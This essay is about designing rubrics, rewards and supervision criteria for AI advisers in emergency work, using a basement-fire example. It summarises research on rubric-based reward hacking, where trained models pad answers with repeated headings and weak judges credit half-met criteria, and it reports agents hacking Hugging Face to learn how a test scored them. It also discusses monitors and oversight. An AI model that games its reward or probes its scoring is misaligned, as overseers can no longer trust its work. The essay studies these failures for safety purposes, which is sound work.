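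Rubrics assume that each criterion has one right verdict. When good experts interpret the same evidence differently, the designers can instead score an answer by how many of them share it. The script concordance test, which medical schools have used for decades, does this for judgments under uncertainty. The examinee reads a short case and a hypothesis, learns one new fact, and says how it changes the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts has already answered the same question. The usual formula is

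credit = experts who chose that answer / experts who chose the most popular answer

For the basement fire, the hypothesis might be that the fire is confined to the kitchen, and the new fact that the living room is very hot but quiet. If ten officers had answered as follows, the credits would be:

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

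An adviser that answers −1 gets half credit, because it identifies which way the evidence points but gives it less weight than most officers do. The test suits tacit knowledge because it doesn't require the officers or the adviser to explain their answers.

McCoy and colleagues published a version for language models in 2025, with 750 questions from ten medical datasets. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8 per cent, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but fell short of senior trainees and fully qualified specialists. They chose the extreme answers too often, and often treated a new fact as significant when it should have changed nothing. These models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor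 guide to current ones. Overreaction to new evidence is still worth testing in any adviser that follows radio traffic.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) builds similar questions from the records of real emergency patients and presents the evidence in stages, as it would arrive in the hospital. Two emergency physicians gave exactly the same answer only 52.6 per cent of the time, and a third settled the differences. But their rankings of the possible diagnoses at the end of a case correlated 0.77, so they agreed fairly well on what was probably wrong with the patient and much less on how much each fact should change their judgment. *ER-Reason* therefore scores a model by its distance from the physicians' settled answer. If they settled on +2, answering +1 is penalised a quarter as much as answering −2.

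The script concordance test measures how closely answers match a panel's, and the panel can be wrong. If most officers took the quiet as a sign that the fire was dying, an adviser that correctly suspected the basement would lose points. Where the outcome is known, as it is here, the designers should score against it and use the panel only for cases that nobody can check. They also should not replace the expert panel with language models. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes a trial that did this with six models. That may be adequate for classroom practice, but an AI graded by such a panel would earn points for agreeing with other AIs.

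Klein's ShadowBox method deals with actions instead of beliefs. He designed it to train people when no expert is available to teach them. Trainees read an account of a difficult incident, stopping at several points to rank a few options and write down their reasons. The options may be actions, goals or pieces of information to look for. After each ranking, trainees see the rankings and reasons of a panel of experts, including those of experts who disagreed with the majority.

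The same materials could test an adviser. At the pause in the basement fire, the panel might rank the options as follows: withdraw the crew, check from outside for a basement, bring a second hose, keep spraying. A common way to compare two rankings of n options is Spearman's correlation, where d is the difference between an option's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

If the adviser swaps the last two options, which hardly matters, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The correlation is also 0.8 if it swaps the first two, even though that mistake has someone look for a basement before the crew leaves and could kill the crew. The designers should therefore report separately how often the adviser's first choice matches the panel's, and have officers read the adviser's reasons whenever the two differ.

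## Training an AI on criteria that leave something out

A rubric with gaps can still be good enough for testing. Suppose the fire service's criteria never mention how quiet a room is. An AI adviser that wasn't trained on those criteria has no particular tendency to ignore the quiet, so a high score is still a sign of good advice. But when the score is used as the reward in training, high-scoring advice becomes more likely, whatever the reason for its score. Advice that ignores the quiet loses no points, and if ignoring it leaves room for something that earns points, the adviser will learn to ignore it.

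Developers often train language models with a method called group relative policy optimisation. For each situation the model writes a group of answers, and the method converts each answer's reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for advice to attack the fire from inside and 0 for advice to withdraw, and the adviser writes eight answers about the basement fire, only one of which recommends withdrawing. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each answer that recommends attacking gets an advantage of 0.38 and the one that recommends withdrawing gets −2.65. The largest adjustment therefore makes the only safe answer less likely. Once all eight answers recommend attacking, their rewards are equal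 and the adviser learns nothing more from this fire. A language model whose training text included many accounts of floor collapses might sometimes give the right advice at first, but an incomplete reward would train that ability out of it.

### A hundred fires

Suppose the adviser will deal with 100 fires, 5 of which have a hidden fire in the basement. Attacking from inside is right at the other 95. No officer has been able to explain how to recognize the 5, so the reward is 1 point for every interior attack. An adviser that always attacks scores 100. A second adviser, which has learned some of the lieutenant's sense for trouble, withdraws the crew from all 5 dangerous fires but also from 10 of the others, so it scores 85.

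The fire service cares about something else. It gains 1 point from each attack on a harmless fire and loses 50 from each collapse.

| Policy | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always attack | 100 | 95 − 5 × 50 = −155 |
| Withdraw at the 5 and at 10 harmless fires | 85 | 85 |
| Never attack | 0 | 0 |

The worst policy gets the highest reward. The exact penalty for a collapse hardly matters. If the penalty is c, always attacking is worth 95 − 5c, which is less than 85 whenever c is more than 2. With a penalty of 50, always attacking is even worse than never going in, though a real service would also have to count people waiting inside for rescue.

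The reward for written advice usually comes from an automated judge that reads a description of the fire, so it doesn't depend on whether a floor actually collapses. The judge can reliably penalise advice to attack a fire in a dangerous house only if the description contains the cue and the judge has been given the cue's meaning. In a simulator with realistic floors, a reward that counted collapses would solve the problem, because the AI adviser could find the cue by trial and error.

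### What happens to the things a reward omits

The hundred fires illustrate a general result from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are too limited to maximize every attribute at once, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The reward includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world until it can't increase the reward any further.

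Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute, such as crew safety, were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly without affecting the reward and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes, such as fire control. That would increase the reward, so the system would not yet have settled.

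Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, which could be fire control, x, and crew safety, y. Neither can fall below 0, the true value is x + y, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

A service that starts with x and y both at 3 has a total of 6. If the reward counts only x, the system will raise x to about 4.25 and cut y to 0, so the total will fall to about 4.25. The best possible total is about 6.6.

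The lower the omitted attribute can fall, the worse the final state is. If crew safety could fall to −10, fire control would rise only to 4.32 and the total would be about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this. It assumes, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. Then, for any given level of harm, the system will do at least that much if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

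Neth objects that this doesn't show that an incomplete reward will do harm. If the service had started with 2 of each, for a total of 4, the same system would have improved it to 4.25. The theorem's assumption also excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level, and a fire arguably has one, since a crew has only so many members. He proposes checking instead whether some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. This is easier to check, and if it holds, complete optimisation must leave things worse. Crew safety seems to qualify, because no amount of saved property would make up for losing every crew.

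Emergency work fits some of the model's assumptions better than others. Resources are limited, because a firefighter holding a hose cannot also check for a basement. But developers stop training long before the reward reaches its theoretical maximum, and a commander can reject the adviser's recommendations. Fire control and crew safety also do not always compete. An adviser that learns to read smoke better may improve both, until it runs out of such improvements and starts trading one for the other. Training on an incomplete reward should therefore often help at first and do harm later.

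### What training on rubrics has achieved

Early work on training with rubrics has produced real gains. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model used reference answers to write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. An automated judge then scored 16 answers to each question from the small model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, the judge checked each criterion and a program added up the weighted results. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall. Compared with training with a judge that had no rubric, it improved results by up to 31 per cent in relative terms on HealthBench and up to 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test.

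A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question because it left out what each question required. A fire service that trained its AI adviser on "gives clear and safe advice" would probably have the same problem. But the question-specific rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each, so 20,000 scenarios would need about 150,000 criteria. Officers could not write that many, so a model would have to draft most of them.

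Gunjal and colleagues also compared several sources of reward by testing the trained models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out from training.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

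Training on physicians' rubrics worked no better than training on rubrics a model wrote from reference answers. The test could not have shown what expert interviews add, because it scored answers by physicians' rubrics from the same benchmark, so anything physicians habitually leave out was missing from both training and test. The same model also supplied the reward and graded the test, so the trained models may partly have learned its quirks. The multiple-choice result does not have this last weakness.

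In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to reword questions so that a search engine finds the right documents. They started by having experts grade about 100 rewordings and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and, before training, checked an automated judge's scores against experts' grades. The reward combined the judge's score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

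With this reward, the answer appeared in the top three results for 74.0 per cent of questions. The automatic measure alone gave 71.9 per cent, the same as leaving the questions unchanged. An all-or-nothing reward gave 68.0 per cent, and it usually gave every answer in a group the same score. If a model succeeds one time in ten, all eight of its attempts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, and the model learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher with the expert criteria, at 0.755 instead of 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1.

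Most fire services could obtain a hundred graded examples. But the gain was small, and the questions were general rather than financial. No run used criteria written without experts, so it is unclear how much the experts contributed. Bansal and colleagues also warn that a small group's blind spots can affect everything the trained model does.

### Higher scores for worse answers

Researchers who measured quality separately from the reward have found that it rises and then falls during training, as the theory suggests. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weaker judge and had a stronger judge grade answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. On hard medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31 per cent and began to fall, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 per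 cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. By then, every science answer ran to the maximum length and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of reward hacking, one of which is a judge that misapplies the rubric. They took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. That share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during medical training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a strong one. Often the judge had given credit for a criterion that was only half met. In the same way, an AI adviser that mentioned a fire's heat but not its quiet could earn the points for noticing the mismatch between them.

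The other cause is the rubric itself, and a better judge does not remove it. The three stronger models compared answers from before and after medical training that used the strong judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

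A likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6 per cent penalised faults. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way an answer can go wrong. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are more balanced, at 76.1 and 22.5 per cent. Yet the trained model's HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training, even though judges without a rubric by then preferred the original model's answers. A fire service therefore cannot count on a second rubric to reveal the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version of the training only once. All their judges were language models, so it is not known whether physicians would also prefer the original model's answers.

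More capable systems may investigate how they are scored. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that when OpenAI agents hacked the platform Hugging Face during a security test, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them.

### Patching the rubric

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick is rewarded every time. Leaving out half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine. This requires almost nothing extra, but it mainly slows the decline in scores. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a higher score, 67.5 per cent.

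Other researchers change the criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs them before training. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote criteria in five roles, including user, subject expert and educator. A model trained on these criteria scored 3.4 points higher on hard HealthBench questions than one trained on the best single-role rubric.

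These methods can fill only the gaps that a language model can identify. A fire service could make better use of several roles by asking real people, since a firefighter, a medic and a building inspector would probably leave out different things.

### Penalties and hard limits

The reward for the hundred fires gives the adviser no reason to hold back. The designers could subtract points for keeping a crew inside after two attempts with the hose have failed, even if nobody can explain what the failure means. If two attempts fail at 20 of the 100 fires, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones, a penalty of more than 1 point would teach the adviser to withdraw from all 20. It would then attack 79 harmless fires and 1 dangerous one, for a true value of 79 − 50 = 29, which is well below 85 but far better than −155.

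As in the rubric for the basement fire, points earned elsewhere could make up for the penalty. A hard limit prevents this, because a separate program blocks the advice whatever its score. But the limit also blocks the advice at 16 harmless fires that the crew could have fought from inside, and some of those houses might have people in them.

Penalties also have to describe mistakes the adviser would make. Gunjal and colleagues found that penalties written by a language model made no difference to HealthBench scores, which were 37.2 per cent with and without them. They suspect the model was poor at anticipating serious mistakes, which often takes human experience. Officers can help because interviewers using the critical decision method already ask them what a novice would get wrong.

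A different kind of penalty discourages change in general. Bansal and colleagues subtracted points as the model's answers drifted from the original model's, which should help preserve abilities that no criterion mentions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell provide some theoretical support, proving that if a system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, the designers can write a reward that increases only when the outcome really improves. But a drift penalty measures changes in the model's answers rather than in crew safety, and it also slows useful learning. Bansal and colleagues used the same penalty in every run, so their results do not show how much it helped.

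### Comparisons alongside criteria

Officers who cannot describe a cue may still prefer advice that takes it into account. The designers could ask them to choose between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict their choices, and combine its score with the rubric's. The articulability gap that Spangher and colleagues measured is the best evidence that such a model can capture what criteria leave out, although none of their data came from emergencies.

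Models of people's preferences also have faults. Gunjal and colleagues note that these models need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length. Yang and colleagues point out that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall in quality when they trained systems against such models in 2023. Using both the rubric score and the preference score should make each harder to exploit, particularly if the reward is the lower of the two. If the reward were their average, a high rubric score could offset a low preference score on advice that officers would reject.

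Neth points out that several measures can all miss the same thing. The officers would therefore need to hear recordings of the fires as well as reading descriptions, and the comparisons would take a lot of their time.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, and it may be wrong in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore propose that an AI should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designers wanted. It estimates how probable each possible true reward is:

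P(true | written) ∝ P(written | true, situations the designers had in mind) × P(true)

Suppose the designers were thinking only of ordinary fires when they wrote "1 point per attack". They may have wanted exactly that, or they may have wanted 1 point per successful attack and −50 for a collapse. Both rewards lead to the same advice at ordinary fires, so the written reward is no evidence of which one they wanted.

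The adviser now assesses a house and estimates a 10 per cent chance of collapse. Attacking is worth 1 on the first interpretation and 0.9 − 5 = −4.1 on the second. The average is −1.55, so the adviser recommends withdrawing, which is worth 0. It could be more cautious and choose the action with the best worst case, one of the options that *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes.

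Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments suggest that the approach can reduce harmful side effects in situations the designers did not foresee. Its drawback is excessive caution. With these numbers, the average value of attacking falls below zero once the chance of a collapse passes about 4 per cent. If the adviser cannot tell the dangerous fires from the rest, it has to assume a 5 per cent chance at every fire, so it will never recommend an attack. The method also needs a list of possible true rewards that includes something close to the right one, so somebody has to have thought of collapses, even if the designers don't know the cue.

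### Handing over unfamiliar cases

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to contracts. No contract can provide for every event, so the parties sometimes leave gaps and expect a third party, such as a court, to fill them later with better information. The commander could fill such gaps at a fire if the adviser told him the case was unfamiliar and left the decision to him.

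A reward of 1 point per attack would train the adviser not to ask the commander, because asking earns no points. If asking earned as much as attacking, training would give the adviser no incentive to choose an attack. It is better to have a separate program compare each fire with the training cases and hand the ones that match poorly to the commander.

Suppose this program hands the commander the same 20 fires that the hard limit blocked, which interrupts him at one fire in five. If he judges them all correctly, the true value is 95 − 50 = 45, compared with 29 for the limit. But if he misses one of the 4 dangerous fires, the value drops to −5. Handing over is better than the limit only if he recognises more than 92 per cent of the dangerous fires.

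People can also intervene during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system can keep improving outcomes if a person regularly resets its reward to the attributes that matter most at the time, provided the system wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for the person to react. Neth replies that someone who could measure all those attributes would hardly need a simplified reward. He finds it more plausible for a person to stop the system whenever things are getting worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change, though he concedes that harm can be hard to spot and slow to appear.

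### A panel kept out of training

A panel of fire officers could judge whether training is making the AI adviser better or worse, as long as the designers never use the panel's judgments as a reward. After each stage of training, the officers would compare the adviser's latest advice with its earlier advice on the same fires, without seeing the rubric or knowing which advice is newer. Because they would not have to explain their preferences, they could notice if the advice had lost something that nobody has put into words.

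Mahmoud and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured rubric gaming with judges kept out of training in this way, though their judges were language models. Even these can be expensive, and Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one that supplied the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a cheaper warning sign, based on how closely the model's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it can see the rubric. Its correlations with the stronger judges' rubric scores were between 0.91 and 0.97. But both the warning sign and the judges' scores depend on the rubric, so neither would reveal a cue that the rubric leaves out.

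A human panel can detect a large decline from a small number of cases. If officers preferred the earlier advice in 78 of 100 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 69 to 85 per cent. If they preferred it in 55, the interval would be about 45 to 64 per cent, and the designers could not tell whether the advice had become worse. Only about five in 100 randomly chosen fires would involve a hidden basement fire, so the panel should judge extra cases of that kind and the designers should report those results separately.

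If the designers keep whichever version of the AI the panel likes best, or rewrite the criteria after each verdict, they are gradually training on the panel's judgments, and the panel loses its independence. They should have the panel judge each version on new fires, and reserve a second group of officers to judge only the final version.

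## Criteria for supervising the AI in use

An incident commander using the AI adviser has to judge its advice while the fire burns, so a rubric written for testing is little help. A tester reads a finished answer, has time to score it and usually knows that the main fire was in the basement. The commander has to both judge the advice and act, without knowing where the fire is. His criteria therefore have to specify what to watch, when to step in, what to do then and how long he has.

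The table below turns the cue table for the basement fire into criteria of this kind. The times are invented, and a fire service would have to set its own.

| What to watch | When to step in | What to do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's plan after the hose fails | It still recommends the kitchen after two failed attacks | Stop the attack and bring the crew back to the door | Before a third attack |
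| The adviser's description of the room | The crew finds the room hotter or quieter than the adviser describes | Go by the crew, and correct the adviser once they are out | At once |
| The commander's own expectations | Several things do not fit a kitchen fire | Order everyone out, with or without a reason | At once |
| The age of the adviser's information | A temperature reading has not changed for 30 seconds | Ignore its advice about the room and ask the crew | Until the reading moves again |
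| A warning to leave | The commander sees no reason for it | Withdraw first and check afterwards, unless someone may be trapped | Within 10 seconds |

The last column depends on how long it takes to get out. Suppose the commander needs 10 seconds to notice a problem, 10 to decide and 5 to give the order by radio, and the crew needs 35 to leave. A sign that appears less than a minute before the floor collapses is too late to save them. If the commander first asks the adviser for an explanation, which takes another 20 seconds, he needs 80 seconds' warning.

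The commander also has to remember the criteria under stress. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 American ambulance clinicians, nine of whom said that people under pressure fall back on their training. It also cites a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. Five criteria that the commander has practised will therefore probably help more than twenty printed on a card.

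Experienced officers could supply the first three rows of the table. The last two are harder because the critical decision method needs a real incident, and few officers have had an AI mislead them at a fire. If the designers ask them to imagine it, officers will probably describe a novice's mistakes, since those are the ones they have seen. But a novice who can't handle a situation often hesitates, while a language model may fluently describe the room from a sensor that stopped working a minute ago.

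### Interviews about work that does not exist yet

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, has adapted the knowledge audit to this problem. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a 90-minute interview. In the first half hour, the interviewer explains what the planned system would do, then asks about the hardest parts of the job, the automation people already use and, briefly, one difficult incident. The remaining hour is about working with the new system.

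Several of its questions could produce supervision criteria: how experts would know that "something's amiss with your automated partner's performance", what they would not want a digital team member to do, in what conditions the present system gives unreliable information, and which part of the job they would be most uneasy about handing to a new person. The question about unreliable information is probably the most useful because people can answer it from experience, whereas they can only guess what it looks like when a language model goes wrong. For example, a commander who knows that radios cut out in concrete stairwells can work out that the adviser will lose the crew's readings there.

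McDermott and colleagues used the audit with Army battalion staff to plan a tool that would simulate missions and warn of changes. They concentrated on six of the audit's ten themes, which include whether people can see what the system is doing, redirect it, and tell when to trust it. MITRE (2020) later modified the questions for six experts in wargaming. In *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024) used them for US Space Force software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes. They added a question about which tasks people would refuse to hand over, however well the software performed.

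Three of the people Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed tested the software's new features and recorded why its plans failed, so they knew its mistakes firsthand. A fire service should likewise interview whoever tests its adviser. It should also change how the interview begins. McDermott and colleagues' sample description of the Army tool lists only what the tool can do, which gives an expert no basis for predicting failures. The designers could instead show officers a dozen bad answers from the adviser's tests and ask how they would have noticed each one during a fire. They could also keep the officers' predictions and compare them with the failures that occur in the first year.

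Integrated cognitive analysis combines interviews with modelling. *A Strategy for Determining Optimal Crewing in Future Vertical Lift* (Ernst, Roth and colleagues, 2019) sets out a first version with five activities, and Ernst, Militello and Roth later describe six. The analysts describe the future work, find out what thinking the job requires, and identify the new demands the technology will create. They use these findings to propose designs, then work out how the people and machines depend on each other, simulate the arrangement, and compare the options.

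The Army used this method to decide how many crew its future helicopters would need. According to Militello, the nine-month project concluded that complex attack and reconnaissance missions would need full crews, and that smaller crews relying more on automation would probably be feasible only for predictable missions such as resupply. NASA later used the method to recommend crewing for Mars missions. Both projects concerned future missions, so there were no results to check the recommendations against. Militello also says the method is very labour-intensive.

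A fire service could use a smaller version to test whether the commander has time to supervise at all. He is already listening to several crews, watching the building and calling for resources. If a simulation showed that he missed radio messages whenever he checked the adviser, the service would need a second officer to check it, because rewriting the criteria would not help. The service can find this out sooner than the Army could, because it can try a prototype at its own training ground.

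### What ambulance crews would hand over

Hou and colleagues carried out their interviews in June and July 2025. They asked the clinicians to imagine an AI that was always right, and sorted their suggestions into eleven kinds of help:

- transcribing speech, recording the times of events and writing reports
- keeping track of protocol steps, calculating doses and double-checking drugs before a crew gives them
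- answering quick medical questions, discussing a case, interpreting data such as heart tracings and suggesting diagnoses
- guiding the collection of data, for example by improving the light for a photograph.

Ten of the eleven apply while a crew is assessing or treating a patient. Few apply when the crew arrives or first meets the patient. The researchers decided which stage each suggestion belonged to partly from their own expertise, so this pattern is partly their judgment. (They also write at one point that clinicians rarely imagined AI in assessment and treatment, which contradicts their own table.)

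Because the imagined AI never made mistakes, the list shows what clinicians would like, not what they would accept from a real system. Nineteen of the 25 clinicians worried about inaccurate or invented answers. How to supervise a fallible AI depends partly on how quickly a person can check its answers. A medic can check a dose in seconds, so the rule can be simple, such as reading the dose aloud against a chart. A medic may not learn whether a diagnosis was right until the patient reaches hospital, if ever, and so needs criteria for noticing when the patient's condition does not develop as the diagnosis predicts.

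Nineteen of the 25 had also learned to expect information to be wrong by the time it reached them. Callers panic, dispatchers have to fit what they are told into fixed categories, and radios are hard to hear. One service logs both an injured toe and an amputation as "injury major". A clinician there had several times gone to a patient with abdominal pain and found a cardiac arrest. Another clinician hears that a patient is unresponsive, and seconds later reads a note about seizures.

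Information is also lost at the hospital, because crews keep much of what they have seen and done in their heads and report it aloud when they arrive. A radio message sent on the way can fail when the ambulance goes under a bridge, and some hospital staff don't take the crew's report seriously. A transcript could preserve some of this information. But if the dispatch category is wrong, an AI that read only that category would start with the same error as the crew, and its advice would agree with everything else on the screen. A supervision criterion for ambulance crews should therefore tell them to distrust the AI's advice as soon as the patient does not match the call, and to correct the AI's record before asking it anything else.

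Hou and colleagues suggest that an AI should stop prompting in the most urgent cases and only collect data. That makes sense for a cardiac arrest, where the crew follows a drilled protocol and an interruption does harm. At the basement fire, the same rule would stop the AI from giving a warning when it was most valuable. There the designers could instead limit the AI to short statements that something expected has not happened.

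In *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*, Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon (2026) used the critical decision method with four experienced call handlers at West Midlands Police to find out where AI would help. They distinguished effort that adds little to the decision, such as searching several systems for a caller's location, from effort that improves it, such as working out what kind of incident a confused caller is describing. They recommend automating the location search, provided the handler can review the result.

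They also conclude that automatic recognition of emergencies would bring little benefit, because the handlers said that most emergencies are obvious within a minute. This is less convincing, because a handler who misses an emergency may never find out, so his estimate of how obvious emergencies are leaves out the ones he missed. The clinician who kept finding cardiac arrests behind calls about abdominal pain had seen the results of such mistakes, though in a different country and service.

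### Systems that already judge emergency calls

Some emergency services already use software to judge calls or influence what happens to them. Nashville's emergency communications department uses the system presented in *LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) to review how staff handle 911 calls. The system runs after the call has ended and is used only for training.

Its criteria come from the department's written manuals. With help from quality assurance staff, the researchers broke these down into 2,215 requirements covering 57 types of call and six life-threatening situations. Each applies only under stated conditions. If a snake has bitten the patient, for example, the call-taker should tell the caller not to raise the limb, but for other animal bites the advice is to raise it. The researchers wrote the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must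 happen and when. The rule about asking for an address early in the call is

◇[0, τ] (the call-taker asks for the address)

where ◇ means "at some point" and [0, τ] limits this to the first τ turns of the conversation. A language model answers small questions, such as whether the caller mentioned a snake, and the logic combines the answers. If the model's stated confidence in an answer is below 70 per cent, the system passes that check to a person.

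The same language could express part of the commander's rubric. With □ for "at all times", one criterion for the adviser would be

□ (two attacks with the hose have failed → ◇[0, 30 s] the adviser suggests that the fire is elsewhere)

A program could watch for this and alert the commander if the 30 seconds ran out. But somebody has to recognise that an attack has failed, and no formula could express the lieutenant's unease. In Nashville, too, some rules require tacit skill because they depend on a judgment, such as whether a scene is unsafe for police. The language model makes that judgment from the transcript, in place of an experienced reviewer.

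In Nashville the system reviewed 1,701 real calls, and people also reviewed 1,244 of them. The system used GPT-4o, now an old model. Measured against the department's own reviewers, its F1 score was about 0.96 on the three checks that apply to every call and 0.94 on the others. It still scored 0.94 when a form counted as right only if every entry was right. The same model scored 0.59 on whole forms when given the manuals and worked examples but no logic.

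The whole-form score is surprisingly high. If errors were independent, a form with ten entries, each 95 per cent likely to be right, would be entirely right only about 60 per cent of the time. Either the mistakes cluster in a few calls or the scores are not comparable. The time saved also looks overstated. Chen and colleagues report 311.85 hours, which is exactly 11 minutes for each of the 1,701 calls, including those people reviewed anyway. At that rate, the 457 calls the system reviewed alone would save about 84 hours.

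None of this evidence is independent, because three of the six authors work for the department and the other three developed the system with them. It also measures whether the software agrees with reviewers about the manual, not whether callers get better help.

Long Beach, California, has gone further by having software score dispatchers' judgment. *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls* (Buono, 2026) reports that the city receives about 600,000 calls a year and that national standards call for reviewing at least 2 per cent. The city's new software, CommsCoach AI, is meant to score every call for professionalism, tone, follow-up questions and judgment. The scores count towards each dispatcher's evaluation, and supervisors review the calls the software flags. The city was piloting the program in February 2026.

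A written protocol can supply follow-up questions, but tone and judgment depend much more on tacit skill. Buono's report does not explain how the software defines tone and judgment, or whether experienced dispatchers agree with its scores. The city's director of emergency communications promised that AI "will not replace human judgment", but the software will be used to grade that judgment. A good dispatcher sometimes leaves the script because a caller is whispering or a child has picked up the phone. If the software marks that down, staff will learn to stay on the script, much as a model in training learns whatever its rubric rewards. The report gives no independent evaluation, and the company's statement that about 250 other call centres use the product is not evidence that it works well.

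*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that a system from the Danish company Corti listens to every medical call to the Seattle Fire Department. Since December 2023, it has prompted dispatchers during calls to direct some callers to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. Dispatchers make the decision and are not penalised for ignoring a prompt. Callers were not told that an AI was listening.

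Corti says that dispatchers follow the department's protocols in every decision, so the official criteria are the written protocols. But the department's 2019 agreement with Corti describes software that trains itself on real calls and analyzes intonation. Such software may also learn habits that no protocol contains, including bad ones. The article does not make clear how much the current prompts depend on the protocols and how much on training from calls.

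The department's medical director credited the prompts with a 50 per cent rise in calls sent to the nurse line, which the department later corrected to 32 per cent. He had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the line more consistently, but they did not. The department has no figures on whether patients do better or worse. Danish research found that Corti's software recognised cardiac arrest faster than dispatchers did, with more false alarms, but recognising cardiac arrest is a different task from deciding who can safely wait.

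A rise of 32 per cent could mean that more people with minor problems are getting suitable care, or that more people who need an ambulance are waiting for one. To tell which, the department would have to follow up the diverted callers and count how many needed an ambulance. It should do the same for callers whom dispatchers kept on the emergency line against a prompt. Until it has those numbers, its dispatchers are allowed to overrule the software but have no evidence about when they should. The medical director nevertheless said in 2025 that the next step was to use the prompts for more serious calls.

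### How many alarms are real

A commander can't check every recommendation, so the designers may add a monitor, a separate program that raises an alarm when the adviser recommends something dangerous. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are dangerous, and that the monitor catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It then raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are correct.

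Most of the alarms are false because harmless recommendations far outnumber dangerous ones. Flagging fewer harmless recommendations greatly reduces the proportion of false alarms, whereas catching more dangerous ones hardly changes it.

| Monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
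| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |

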